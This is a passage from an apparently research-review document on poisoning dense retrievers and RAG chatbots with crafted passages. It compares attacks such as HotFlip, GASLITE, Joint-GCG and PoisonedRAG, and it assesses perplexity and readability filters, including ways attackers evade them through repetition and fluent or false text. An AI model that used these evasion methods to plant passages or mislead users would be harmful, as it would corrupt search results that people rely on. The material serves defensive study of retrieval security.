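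Li and colleagues compared three sizes of the Qwen3 retriever to see whether larger models resist the attack better. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 25.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 11.0% for the largest. It also fell on MS MARCO, but on Natural Questions the middle model resisted the attack slightly better than the largest. Training may matter at least as much as size. ReasonEmbed starts from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model and has extra training for queries that require reasoning. But on HotpotQA the attack succeeded against it more than twice as often as against the Qwen3 retriever of the same size, and on MS MARCO about 30 times as often.

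GTE's perfect record is unexplained. It may come from the model's use of context on both sides of each token, but the experiment that converted a small Qwen3 model to work this way gave that idea little support. GTE's developers have not published full details of its training. Several models also share the name GTE. The one in the black-hole study is much smaller, and inserted vectors filled 68% of its top-ten places on HotpotQA.

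### Do narrow cones predict vulnerability?

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues also tested whether geometry predicts these differences. They left out Contriever because vector length would have distorted the comparison. Across the other seven retrievers, the correlation between average cosine and the attack's success on MS MARCO was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it mostly reflects a difference between two small groups of retrievers. The attack succeeded for less than 1% of MS MARCO queries on four of the seven retrievers and for 6–10% on the other three. Something else could explain the difference between the groups. For example, two of the three more vulnerable retrievers had training aimed at reasoning. The researchers also tested 36 correlations (two measures of geometry against six outcomes on three collections),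 so about two could be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. They report no comparable link between average cosine and poisoning on Natural Questions or HotpotQA, where the order of the retrievers is quite different. Linq was one of the safest on MS MARCO but the second most vulnerable of the seven on HotpotQA.

The second measure, IsoScore, is close to 1 when the vectors vary about equally in every dimension and low when a few dimensions account for most of the variation. Its correlation with the attack's success was 0.65 on Natural Questions, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO. With seven retrievers, none of these correlations is statistically significant, but all are positive. The black-hole theorem would suggest this, because hubs are stronger when the vectors vary in many directions. A third property, how strongly the network's layers can magnify their inputs,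 had essentially no relationship with poisoning on two of the three collections.

A better test is to change the geometry directly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 retriever with a penalty for high cosines between passages. This widened the cone. On a collection of financial questions, the average cosine fell from 0.80 to 0.14, while ordinary retrieval was exactly as good as before. But the retriever did not become consistently more robust to misspellings, synonyms and other changes to the query, even though a narrow cone had strongly predicted trouble with some of these.

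That is a reason not to treat the correlations as causes, but it leaves the question open for poisoning, because the test covered only changes to the query. In the rough model of hubs, an average cosine of 0.14 would still put a central vector more than seven standard deviations ahead of random texts. Widening the cone that much might therefore do little to stop an attacker, even if narrow cones are part of the cause.

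### Stronger attacks and narrower targets

The low success rates for large retrievers seem to conflict with Ben-Tov and Sharif's results. When they attacked the smallest version of Qwen3 with GASLITE, their passages reached the top ten for every known query. They had the same success with Stella, a retriever with 1.5 billion parameters, and with another member of the GTE family.

The two studies tested different attacks, however. Ben-Tov and Sharif made a separate passage for each query, knowing its exact wording. Li and colleagues tried to cover thousands of unseen questions on every topic with 50 passages. On most older retrievers, GASLITE's own success also fell steeply from the easier task to the harder one. A retriever can therefore be defenceless against an attacker who knows the query but still be hard to attack with a few passages meant for unseen queries on any topic.

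HotFlip is also the weaker search method, as its results against E5 with a single known query showed. Some of the numbers for large retrievers may therefore be low because HotFlip missed passages that would have worked. The comparison of Qwen3 sizes has the same problem, since a bigger network could be harder to search. Li and colleagues describe their attack as "the worst-case upper bound on attack effectiveness", but it is the worst case only in terms of the attacker's access to the model, and a better search with the same access could do more damage.

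On queries about one subject, which fall between the two extremes, Ben-Tov and Sharif found the small Qwen3 retriever about as vulnerable as the average older one. Stella was slightly more robust, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of running their search on larger models. These studies did not test GASLITE on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter retrievers. Running the simulated perfect attack on them would take little compute, because it requires no search for text, and would show whether GTE resisted HotFlip because of its geometry or because HotFlip is a weak attack.

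### Moving an attack to another retriever

Unreadable passages made for one retriever rarely work on others, which suggests that they don't exploit a geometry all retrievers share. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues tested every pairing of their eight retrievers on all three collections, with 50 passages each time, and the success rate was always below 1%. Passages made for other retrievers failed even on Contriever, which is otherwise very easy to attack.

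This extends the earlier results for older models to large ones. Many retrievers may have hubs, but a text near the centre of one retriever's queries is evidently not near the centre of another's. An attacker without the target's weights could still train a copy of the target and attack the copy. Li and colleagues did not test this, partly because a poor copy would make the target look safer than it is.

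*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer in a different setting, attacks on chatbot agents that store notes from past conversations and retrieve them by vector similarity. The attacker gets the agent to store a note containing a short trigger that resembles a name, and the agent retrieves that note when a later query contains the same trigger. Triggers optimized on one embedding model often worked on others.

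The result is consistent with the failures above because the trigger is in both the note and the query. Shared words raise similarity on almost any retriever, so the attack depends much less on the particular features of one network. An adversarial passage for ordinary search has to match queries that the attacker does not control.

Wang and colleagues also compared eight embedding models and found that triggers tended to transfer better to those with narrower cones. E5 and ANCE had high cosines between random texts, while MiniLM and the cosine version of MPNet had low ones, and transfer to that version of MPNet was weaker. Seven of the eight models were also in Ben-Tov and Sharif's study, so this is limited independent support for their hypothesis. It shows that a second kind of attack follows a similar pattern across much the same retrievers, but some other difference between E5 and MiniLM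 could explain both results.

### Which links are causal

The evidence is strongest for vector length. Capping vector length defeated existing attack passages on Contriever, and an attack that had to keep its vectors short did far worse on a closely related model. For other dot-product retrievers, the effect probably depends on how much extra length their encoders allow, and nobody has explained why Contriever allows so much.

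There is also causal evidence that a vector's position matters. Vectors inserted at cluster centres appear in a large share of results, and shifting the collection's centre removes most of them. The only broad test on large retrievers used HotFlip, so it remains uncertain how easily text can reach those positions.

The link between narrow cones and vulnerability to poisoning is a correlation from a few overlapping sets of models. It has a plausible mechanism, but it was clear on only one of three collections in the study of large retrievers. Poisoning the Qwen3 retriever before and after the training that widened its cone would be an obvious next test. Until someone does that, a low average cosine is weak evidence that a retriever is safe. The explanations for GTE's resistance and for the apparent benefit of size are still guesses.

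## Perplexity filters tested on text optimised only for similarity

A perplexity filter measures only how predictable a passage is as language, and it needs no access to the retriever or its vectors. Most of the searches described so far did not optimise for predictability. The gibberish they produced should be the easiest text for a filter to catch, so these tests show roughly the best that a filter can do.

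### How the filter works

To set up a perplexity filter, the operator of a collection chooses a language model. Most of the tests below use GPT-2, a small English model that OpenAI released in 2019. The operator computes the perplexity of a sample of legitimate passages and uses the results to choose a threshold. With 1,000 passages, a threshold just below the tenth-highest perplexity flags ten of them, a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter then scores every other passage and removes those above the threshold, either from the whole collection in advance or from the results of each search.

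Some researchers set the perplexity threshold to give a fixed false-positive rate and report how much of the attack text the filter catches. Others set it to catch a fixed share of the attack text and report how much legitimate text the filter also removes. The second method shows how much the perplexities of the two kinds of text overlap, but an operator could not use it without a sample of the attack text.

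### Results on unreadable passages

Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2 to compare ten of their adversarial passages for Contriever with ordinary Wikipedia passages. Average log-likelihood per token separated the two groups almost perfectly. Ten passages are a small sample, but these ten were enough for the attack to reach the top 20 for almost every test question, so removing them would have stopped it.

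On Quora, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) compared crafted passages with the legitimate ones that ranked first, which an attacker has to outrank. Perplexity again separated HotFlip's text easily. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) also found higher perplexity under GPT-2 for 100 malicious documents than for 100 randomly chosen clean ones.

For each of their tasks, Song and colleagues found the GPT-2 perplexity threshold that would catch 90% of the crafted texts, then measured how much of the task's real text it would also remove.

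| Legitimate text | False positives, strongest search | False positives, HotFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from a paraphrase dataset | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Quora questions | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Newspaper articles used for document search | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Lines of conversation | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| News articles used for summarising | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Conversation has the highest figure, perhaps because the lines are short and informal. A language model has little context for the first few words of any text, and in a short line those words have a large effect on the average.

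These thresholds still let through one crafted text in ten, which could be enough for an attacker who can try several. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example from attacks that hide instructions in text a chatbot retrieves, such as an email. In tests with Gemini 1.5, a perplexity filter with a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary spam emails caught 75% of the attack strings made of random-looking tokens. In a later test with Gemini 2.0, again with a 1% false-positive rate, the best such string succeeded in 97.8% of cases despite the filter. The researchers had not designed the strings to evade the filter, but they generated several and reported the most successful, which evidently had a perplexity below the threshold. These strings targeted a chatbot, not a retriever, so the 75% may not apply to search, but an attacker who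 submits many passages could also find one that passes by chance.

Ben-Tov and Sharif set a stricter threshold, at the highest perplexity of any benign passage, so that the filter would remove no benign passages. The filter still caught the passages that their attack, GASLITE, had optimised for E5 without regard to fluency. Each of these passages opens with a readable message, but the 100 crafted tokens after it keep the average perplexity high.

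In *Joint-GCG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity with a newer model, Llama 3. Their attack optimises a passage to mislead both the retriever and the chatbot that reads its results. When the attack had no limit on perplexity, its passages had clearly higher perplexities than those in the MS MARCO collection. They report this shift in the distribution but not how many passages a particular threshold would catch.

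The results are less consistent when an attacker adds crafted tokens to an existing document. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) used HotFlip to get irrelevant documents retrieved, putting the tokens in one place or scattering them through the document. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 and report a figure of 143 for clean documents.

| Retriever | Natural Questions, one place | Natural Questions, scattered | Finance questions, one place | Finance questions, scattered |
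|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 989 | 1,827 | 274 | 631 |
| ANCE | 5,726 | 12,021 | 466 | 1,095 |
| Multilingual E5 | 113 | 392 | 86 | 252 |
| GTE Large | 224 | 447 | 113 | 303 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that perplexity detects gradient-based attacks. That fits the figures for Contriever and ANCE, but in three of the eight cases where the attack tokens were all in one place, the altered documents had lower perplexity than the clean ones. Scattering the tokens raised perplexity in every case, probably because each odd token also makes the normal words after it harder to predict.

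The paper prints the figure of 143 for both collections, although the figures for altered documents differ between them, so one of the 143s may be a copying error. The paper also gives single figures, not distributions, so readers can't tell from the table how many clean documents a threshold would remove.

### Legitimate text with high perplexity

The average can be misleading because a few legitimate passages may have very high perplexities. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1 for 495 clean Natural Questions passages under Llama-2-7B, a larger model than GPT-2. Perplexity cannot go below 1, so such a large standard deviation must come from passages far above the mean. In the most extreme case, 494 passages with a perplexity of 24.5 and one at about 2,270 would give almost exactly these figures. The real distribution is probably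 less lopsided, but some passages must have perplexities well above 100.

Other collections vary less. Clean finance documents had a mean of 20.1 and a standard deviation of 13.9, and HotpotQA had a mean of 13.3. A threshold that works well on one collection could therefore remove too much of another, or catch too little.

Legitimate text can be hard to predict. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* mentions code, web addresses and mathematics. A table converted to plain text may become a string of names and numbers without connecting sentences. Specialist prose can also be hard to predict if the language model's training data included little on the subject. For example, GPT-2 may predict the pieces of a compound's name poorly even though the name is clear to a chemist.

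*Someone Hid It* (2026) describes an attack that adds ten unusual tokens to a genuine document to push it down the rankings. In tests on collections of about 50,000 documents from BRIGHT, a set of difficult search tasks, some untouched documents had higher perplexities than the altered ones. A threshold high enough to spare all the legitimate documents would therefore have missed the attack. A filter that scores whole documents would have the same difficulty with a short addition meant to promote a document instead.

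### How averaging hides a short addition

Suppose a normal passage has 100 tokens and a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds 10 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole passage is

$$\left(20^{100} \times 5{,}000^{10}\right)^{1/110} \approx 33$$

The added tokens have 250 times the perplexity of the rest of the passage, but they raise the perplexity of the whole passage only from 20 to 33. That is close to the mean of 29.0 for clean Natural Questions passages under Llama-2-7B, so a filter that scores whole passages would probably let this one through.

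A filter can reduce this problem by scoring short windows of text and using the worst score. *SCI-Defense* (2026) uses this method to protect search systems that rank candidates with a language model. GPT-2 estimates the probability of each token, and the filter averages the results over consecutive windows of ten tokens. In the example above, the worst window has a perplexity of 5,000 if the ten added tokens fill it exactly. If they split evenly across two windows, each has a perplexity of about 316, which still stands out.

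If a program cuts the text into windows first and scores each one separately, the language model has no context for the beginning of each window, so the first tokens seem less predictable than they really are. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) discusses this problem for documents too long for a model to process at once. With windows of ten tokens, the problem would affect a large share of the text. *SCI-Defense* mostly avoids it by scoring the tokens in context and grouping them afterwards. Another solution is to overlap the windows so that the model has some earlier text as context, but this takes more computing.

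Windows also give a legitimate passage more chances to fail. A passage of 110 tokens has 11 windows of ten. If each legitimate window had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 10% of legitimate passages would be flagged. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using the worst window of each legitimate passage, which makes it higher than a threshold based on whole passages. A single web address or unusual name could produce a passage's worst window.

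### Tests of windows on retrieval collections

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, tested both methods on retrieved passages. Their main attack was PoisonedRAG, which adds several passages for each target question to make a chatbot give a false answer. The passages combine text meant to get them retrieved with readable false information, so they are not pure gibberish. The false-positive rates below are for collections with no attack, and the other columns show the share of PoisonedRAG passages the filter missed.

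| Collection | False positives, whole passage | False positives, windows | Missed, whole passage | Missed, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.7% | 13.6% | 40.7% | 29.2% |
| MS MARCO | 20.5% | 12.4% | 41.6% | 28.5% |
| HotpotQA | 21.7% | 8.5% | 58.7% | 27.4% |

Using windows reduced both kinds of error on every collection, and a short window also worked best in Google DeepMind's tests. But on Cheng and colleagues' collections, the windowed filter still missed more than a quarter of the attack passages and removed around a tenth of the legitimate ones. It did much worse here than on pure gibberish, probably because the readable part of each attack passage is easy to predict.

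Cheng and colleagues' own method, RAGuard, splits each passage into two parts. It removes the passage if either part has unusually high perplexity or if the difference in perplexity between the parts is unusually large. It sets its thresholds using 1,000 random passages from the collection. Its false-positive rate on the three collections was 2.5–6.3% with no attack, and it missed 3.8–7.6% of PoisonedRAG passages. However, RAGuard also removes passages that are suspiciously similar to the query, so these figures do not show how well perplexity works alone.

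The false-positive rate on MS MARCO is lower than the thresholds would suggest. RAGuard's test for differences between the two parts removes 5% of the random sample, the most extreme 2.5% at each end, but the full method removed only 2.5% of the retrieved passages. Retrieved passages may be tidier than random ones. If so, an operator who filters search results should set the threshold using search results.

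### Ten passages among 8.8 million

The MS MARCO collection has 8,841,823 passages. If an attacker adds ten, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 88,000 legitimate passages. Even if it catches all ten adversarial ones, only about one in 8,800 flagged passages will be adversarial, too few for a person to find by reading through them.

For half of the flagged passages to be adversarial, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 880,000. An operator would have to score a very large number of legitimate passages to measure a rate that low. Ben-Tov and Sharif's threshold had no false positives among the benign passages used to set it, but it could have some among others. If a threshold were set at the highest perplexity among 1,000 randomly chosen legitimate passages, a new legitimate passage would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding it. In a collection the size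 of MS MARCO, the filter would wrongly flag about 8,800 passages.

A very high perplexity threshold may still catch pure gibberish. Some of HotFlip's documents for ANCE would probably stand out even among millions of others. The base rate is a greater problem for milder text, because an operator has to lower the threshold into the range of ordinary text to catch it.

The operator could also delete the flagged passages without reading them. This could remove a large share of the code or the articles on a technical subject, while leaving the rest of the collection almost intact. Some users could then no longer find what they need, even though overall search accuracy might barely change. Losing a random 1% of the collection instead would do little harm, because many questions have more than one good answer.

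Filtering only the search results avoids scoring the whole collection, but it still produces false positives. If 1% of legitimate passages exceed the threshold independently of one another, about one top-ten list in ten will lose at least one of them. The system can replace it with the next result, so the harm depends on whether the removed passage was the only one with the answer.

### Choosing the language model

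Pathmanathan and colleagues report a GPT-2 perplexity of 143 for clean Natural Questions text, compared with the mean of 29.0 under Llama-2-7B. The samples were different, but a threshold of 100 would be below the GPT-2 figure and far above the Llama-2-7B figure.

Such gaps arise partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a rare name a probability of 1 in 10,000. The name's perplexity is 10,000 if the first model treats it as one token, but only 10 if the second divides it into four. An operator who changes the language model therefore has to set a new threshold.

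A stronger model should in principle make a better filter. It will have been trained on more code and specialist prose, so it should assign such text lower perplexity, while random tokens remain hard to predict. But the evidence for this is thin. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG passages with GPT-2, 4.9% with the multilingual Bloomz-560M and 6.6% with a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Facebook.

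Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger models work better and count GPT-2 among them, but they do not give its size. The GPT-2 in *SCI-Defense* has 124 million parameters, and if they used the same version, the smallest model did best. The Facebook model also had fewer false positives than GPT-2 in all 12 combinations of attack and collection. The Facebook model may have been no worse at telling the two kinds of text apart, because a stricter threshold would have caught more of the attack while producing more false positives. A fairer test would compare the models at the same false-positive rate.

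When Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) used HotFlip against DIVER, a retriever built on a large language model, the crafted passages often mixed languages and writing systems. A model trained mainly on English would probably assign these passages high perplexity, but it might do the same to a legitimate passage in Thai or Arabic. A multilingual model should assign lower perplexity to legitimate passages in those languages and still assign higher perplexity to text that switches suddenly between languages.

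The retrieval tests described here used English collections, so they don't show how many false positives a perplexity filter would produce in other languages. Bloomz is multilingual, but Cheng and colleagues tested it only on English text. Even a multilingual model will predict text better in some languages than in others, so a filter with a single threshold would remove more legitimate text in the languages where the model is weakest. An operator could set a separate threshold for each language, but would then need enough legitimate text in each one and a rule for passages that mix languages.

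## Text that passes a perplexity filter, and whether people can read it

An attacker who expects a perplexity filter can search for passages that are both similar to the target queries and easy for a language model to predict. Most of the tests in the last section did not include this kind of adaptive attack.

Some passages that pass a perplexity filter are still gibberish. Others are in readable English but do not answer the query, and an attacker may also write a clear, relevant answer that is false. As a defence, a filter that checks whether text makes sense might remove the gibberish, but it is not designed to remove false answers that are clearly written.

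### Repeating text to lower its perplexity

Repeating a phrase is an easy way to make text predictable, because a language model assigns a high probability to a phrase that has already appeared, even if it is nonsense. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, clean documents from a collection of financial questions and answers had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 46.6, while documents crafted to deliver hidden instructions to a chatbot averaged 154.1. Repeating the malicious text within the document lowered that average to 14.4, less than a third of the clean average.

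Because perplexity is a geometric average, these numbers give a rough idea of how well GPT-2 predicted the second copy. If the two copies are equally long and the second has a perplexity of $r$, then

$$\sqrt{154.1 \times r} \approx 14.4$$

and $r$ is about 1.35. GPT-2 therefore gave a typical token in the second copy a probability of about 74%. The calculation treats an average over many documents as if it were a single document, but it explains why one repetition is enough.

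The result shows that an attacker can easily defeat a perplexity filter that averages over the whole document and has only an upper limit. It does not support the paper's broader conclusion that perplexity filtering is fundamentally flawed. The first copy of the repeated text is as unpredictable as before, so a filter that scores short windows and uses the highest perplexity would still have a good chance of catching it. An operator could also set a lower limit to flag suspiciously predictable text, though this would also flag some song lyrics, forms and legal boilerplate. The paper also states that repetition leaves retrieval unaffected, but it gives no retrieval rates for the repeated text.

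Song and colleagues had already exploited the same weakness in 2020. One of their searches rewards low perplexity as well as similarity, and lets part of the text consist of very common words, which tend to repeat. They describe its output as even less fluent, in the everyday sense, than the gibberish from their unconstrained search. Another search builds the text from words to which a language model assigns high probability, which produces more natural-looking phrases. The table shows how much real text a GPT-2 filter would remove if its threshold were set to catch 90% of the crafted text. For the strongest unconstrained search, the filter would remove at most 5.2% of real text.

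| Legitimate text | Lost when filtering repetitive gibberish | Lost when filtering natural-looking text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from a paraphrase dataset | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Quora questions | 15.8% | 20.5% |
| Newspaper articles used for document search | 29.3% | 13.7% |
| Lines of conversation | 76.5% | 93.8% |
| News articles used for summarising | 52.8% | 59.8% |

A filter that flagged texts at random would lose 90% of the real text to catch 90% of the crafted text. On paraphrases and conversation, a perplexity filter did worse than that against the natural-looking text. Reversing the filter to flag everything below the threshold would hardly help, because on the paraphrase data it would catch only the remaining 10% of the crafted text, along with 5.1% of the real sentences.

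Papers on detection often summarise such results with the area under the curve, or AUC. For a perplexity filter, this is the chance that a randomly chosen planted text has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A perfect filter scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Below 0.5, the planted text usually has the lower perplexity, so a filter that rejects high-perplexity text tends to reject legitimate text first.

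The filter did better on Quora questions and newspaper articles, where it separated most of the crafted text from most of the real text, but almost no operator would accept losing 14–29% of a collection.

### Asking a model whether the text is readable

If low-perplexity text can still be gibberish, a filter could test for gibberish directly. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) tried this by asking GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to rate each text's readability from 0 to 5. It compared this filter with a perplexity filter based on Llama-2-7B.

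Zhang and colleagues tested both filters on two kinds of crafted text. For the first, they adapted BEAST, an attack originally designed to make chatbots break their rules, to retrieval. BEAST builds text from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, so its passages have low perplexity, but the published examples insert a brand name into sentence after sentence until the text is no longer grammatical. The second kind came from their own attack, which works in a similar way but also favors text that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scores as readable.

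In the retrieval test, the attacker wanted a document to appear for queries that mention a particular brand, such as Netflix or Tesla. The legitimate documents came from MS MARCO. Two other tests used prompts meant to make a chatbot give harmful answers or get past a safety classifier, with ordinary user requests as the legitimate text. At each threshold, the filter caught 80% of the crafted text, and the table gives the share of legitimate text it wrongly flagged.

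| Purpose of the text | Attack | Perplexity filter | Readability filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | BEAST | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Retrieval | Zhang and colleagues | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| Harmful answers | BEAST | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Harmful answers | Zhang and colleagues | 99.0% | 25.0% |
| Passing a safety classifier | BEAST | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Passing a safety classifier | Zhang and colleagues | 100.0% | 20.0% |

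The perplexity filter gave almost the same results for the two attacks, as expected if it measures predictability and both attacks produce predictable text. The readability filter caught most of BEAST's text with few or no false positives. But in the retrieval test, on text that Zhang and colleagues had also made readable, it did only slightly better than flagging at random, which would have given a false-positive rate of 80%.

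The retrieval figures are probably less precise than they look, since all four match whole-number counts out of 30 legitimate documents (0, 4, 5 and 19). If the sample was that small, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 10% where none were found, which would mean hundreds of thousands of wrongly flagged passages in a collection the size of MS MARCO. The 63.3% is also uncertain, but even the low end of its plausible range would make the filter useless.

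A scale from 0 to 5 may understate how well the filter could work. If GPT-4o answers in whole numbers, only a few thresholds are possible, and many crafted and legitimate texts will get the same rating. If most texts of both kinds get a 4, the filter must either keep or remove all the texts with that rating, even if GPT-4o could tell the two kinds apart when asked to compare them. A newer model might also judge the texts better than GPT-4o.

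Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded without using GPT-4o. It optimised text for a much smaller model's readability ratings, and the result carried over to GPT-4o. The gibberish that gradient-guided searches produce rarely works on a second retriever, because it exploits the quirks of one network. Text that one model rates as readable is often more readable in general, so keeping the readability model secret gives a defender little protection.

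The published examples from the readable attack wander from one product or service to another without making a point, and each opens by telling the chatbot to say that it hates or loves the brand. A careful reader would probably still notice that something was wrong. A filter for instructions addressed to a chatbot might also catch these passages, but it would not help against an attacker who only wants to push good results down the page.

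### Do people agree with the model?

An appendix to the same paper reports human ratings of readability. Zhang and colleagues took 20 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions for chatbots, and used their method to generate text at seven levels of readability, as scored by the small open model. GPT-4o and three student volunteers then rated the texts from 0 to 5. The students did not know the scores and were told to judge only how easy each text was to read, not whether it was complete.

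| Level according to the open model | Average rating, GPT-4o | Average rating, students |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least readable) | 0.30 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 2.10 | 3.92 |
| 6 | 2.80 | 4.18 |
| 7 (most readable) | 3.55 | 4.22 |

All three measures rise together, so the open model's score tracks something that people recognise as readability. But the students' ratings were higher than GPT-4o's at every level, by between 0.7 and 1.8 points. At the fifth level, the students found the text fairly easy to read, while GPT-4o rated it below the middle of the scale. The students' ratings barely rose after that, which suggests that they stopped noticing faults that still lowered GPT-4o's ratings. If these ratings are typical, models rate readability more strictly than people do, and a casual reader will usually find a passage readable if a model rates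 it as readable.

Only three students rated the texts, and the texts were not planted passages. Zhang and colleagues produced them to match a readability score, without needing them to resemble any query. An attack passage has to do both, and optimizing it to match a group of queries may leave traces that a person would notice. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the score measures readability than that people would find attack passages readable.

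They also make the 63.3% harder to explain. If GPT-4o tends to be strict, it should have rated the planted passages low and ordinary documents higher. Perhaps many MS MARCO passages, which are fragments of web pages, also got low ratings, or perhaps the plain sentence at the start of each planted passage raised its rating. Zhang and colleagues do not report the individual ratings needed to check these explanations.

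In a 2025 study that also retrained SimLM on adversarial passages, Li, Lupart and two colleagues had three information retrieval specialists judge whether adversarial documents answered the query. The specialists looked at 30 documents from each of several attacks. For the researchers' own method, they said that 90% of the documents didn't answer the query and 93% didn't give the same information as the genuine documents they imitated. These judgments measure relevance, not readability, since the specialists would reject a clear passage about the wrong subject as well as gibberish. An experiment that showed people real search results with a few low-perplexity adversarial passages mixed in would better test whether users notice them.

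### What fluency costs the attacker

Requiring fluent text cannot raise the highest similarity an attacker can reach, but only experiments can show how much the attacker loses in practice. Song and colleagues provide one estimate, because they tested their natural-looking text on the same tasks as their strongest unconstrained search.

| Task and measure of success | Unconstrained | Natural-looking |
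|---|---|---|
| Accepted as a paraphrase, news sentences | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Accepted as a paraphrase, Quora questions | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Ranked first among replies, bi-encoder | 99.8% | 86.0% |
| Moved an irrelevant article into the top ten | 49.9% | 12.3% |
| Ranked first as a summary sentence | 99.4% | 30.4% |

Making the text look natural reduces the attack's success by anywhere from nothing to more than two-thirds. Song and colleagues suggest that document search was harder because the queries were short phrases with a narrow meaning, which leaves less room for natural text about something else. The loss was modest for the bi-encoder, the model most like a dense retriever. The natural-looking replies had an average score of 22.15, a little below the unconstrained gibberish but far above the correct replies.

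Those replies were still unrelated to the conversation. On BERTScore, a separate measure of similarity in meaning, they scored −0.10, higher than the gibberish but well below the correct replies. In this study, "natural" refers to how the search builds the text, and nobody rated the replies' readability. Some of the published examples break off or become incoherent after a few words.

Li and Lupart's method lowers perplexity without using a language model to score the text. It makes small changes to the vectors that represent an existing document, and a second network turns the result back into words. That network was trained on ordinary passages, so it tends to choose words that fit together. The researchers attacked SimLM on six datasets and measured perplexity with a small Llama model.

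| Dataset | Top ten, HotFlip | Top ten, new method | Perplexity, HotFlip | Perplexity, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 68.2% | 43.4% | 6,033 | 189 |
| TREC 2020 | 61.7% | 50.0% | 6,391 | 166 |
| Natural Questions | 77.3% | 49.0% | 8,022 | 231 |
| Quora | 52.7% | 32.0% | 59,469 | 462 |
| Finance questions | 58.0% | 37.0% | 6,072 | 159 |
| Touché-2020 (arguments) | 44.9% | 42.2% | 14,038 | 522 |

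The new method reached the top ten less often than HotFlip on all six datasets, usually by a wide margin, but it did better in the top 50 on four of them. So the drop in performance that came with lower perplexity was mostly at the top of the ranking, which matters for a chatbot that uses only a few passages. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with fluency, because the two methods also search in very different ways.

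Li and Lupart still call the output nonsensical. Perplexities in the hundreds would also stand out in many collections. On Quora, where legitimate questions are short and hard to predict, the adversarial text overlapped in perplexity with the genuine documents that ranked first. Li and Lupart conclude that filtering it out would be difficult, but they show this comparison only for Quora. On the finance questions, a perplexity of 159 might be much easier to detect.

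Lower perplexity may help an attacker's passages work on other ranking models. When Li and Lupart moved finished passages from SimLM to other models, the passages from their method outranked at least one relevant document more often than HotFlip's did on most datasets. They suggest that text closer to natural language is better at deceiving other models. A simpler explanation may be that their passages shared more wording with the genuine document on five of the six datasets, since shared words tend to help on any ranker.

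Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the most direct test of an adaptive attack on a dense retriever. They made three versions of GASLITE to evade a perplexity filter and tested them against E5, with ten passages per subject. The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any benign passage. It had caught the ordinary GASLITE passages, but all three adapted versions kept most of the attack's success. Ben-Tov and Sharif plot these results but don't give exact figures. Putting more weight on fluency reduced similarity to the queries only moderately.

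Their threshold was lenient, since a single very strange benign passage is enough to raise it. The adapted passages fell below it, and their perplexities spanned the same range as those of legitimate passages, so a stricter threshold would have removed a good deal of legitimate text as well. One way to check how far the result generalises would be to filter with a language model unrelated to GPT-2, which the attack used to measure fluency.

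Requiring low-perplexity text to be readable as well appears to make it only slightly less likely to rank highly. Zhang and colleagues compared their readable documents with BEAST's on queries about ten brands. On Contriever, the readable documents reached the top five for 46.0% of queries and BEAST's for 53.0%. On GTE-Qwen2, a newer retriever built on a large language model, the readable documents did so for 23.5% and BEAST's for 24.0%. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write a passage that mentioned the brand many times, the passage reached Contriever's top five for only 6% of queries.

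Wang and colleagues ran their Joint-GCG attack on a whole chatbot system, with a limit that kept each passage's perplexity within the normal range for MS MARCO. The chatbot gave the attacker's answer for 73.3% of questions, compared with 96.3% without the limit. The limited attack also ran for half as many steps, so the limit may not account for the whole difference. Because these rates measure the whole system, they may not show which part of it was affected.

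With the limit, the planted passage still reached the top five for every question. Even without optimisation, it did so for at least 98% of questions, because each passage already contained a copy of the question. The limit made the chatbot harder to mislead, but this does not show that fluent text is harder to retrieve. Without optimisation, the passages misled the chatbot about half the time (the paper gives 49% in one place and 54% in another).

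### Passages that are readable, relevant and false

The unoptimised passages in that experiment are themselves an attack. A language model wrote each one to support a wrong answer to a particular question. On MS MARCO, they reached the top five results for 98% of questions with a version of Contriever and 70% with BGE. The system then repeated the wrong answer for 27% to 60% of questions, depending on the retriever, dataset and chatbot.

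Perplexity can hardly detect a lie of this kind, because a false statement may differ from a true one by a single word. Suppose that a 100-token passage about Dell Curry has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker changes the year of his retirement to one that the language model considers ten times less likely. The new perplexity is

$$20 \times 10^{1/100} \approx 20.5$$

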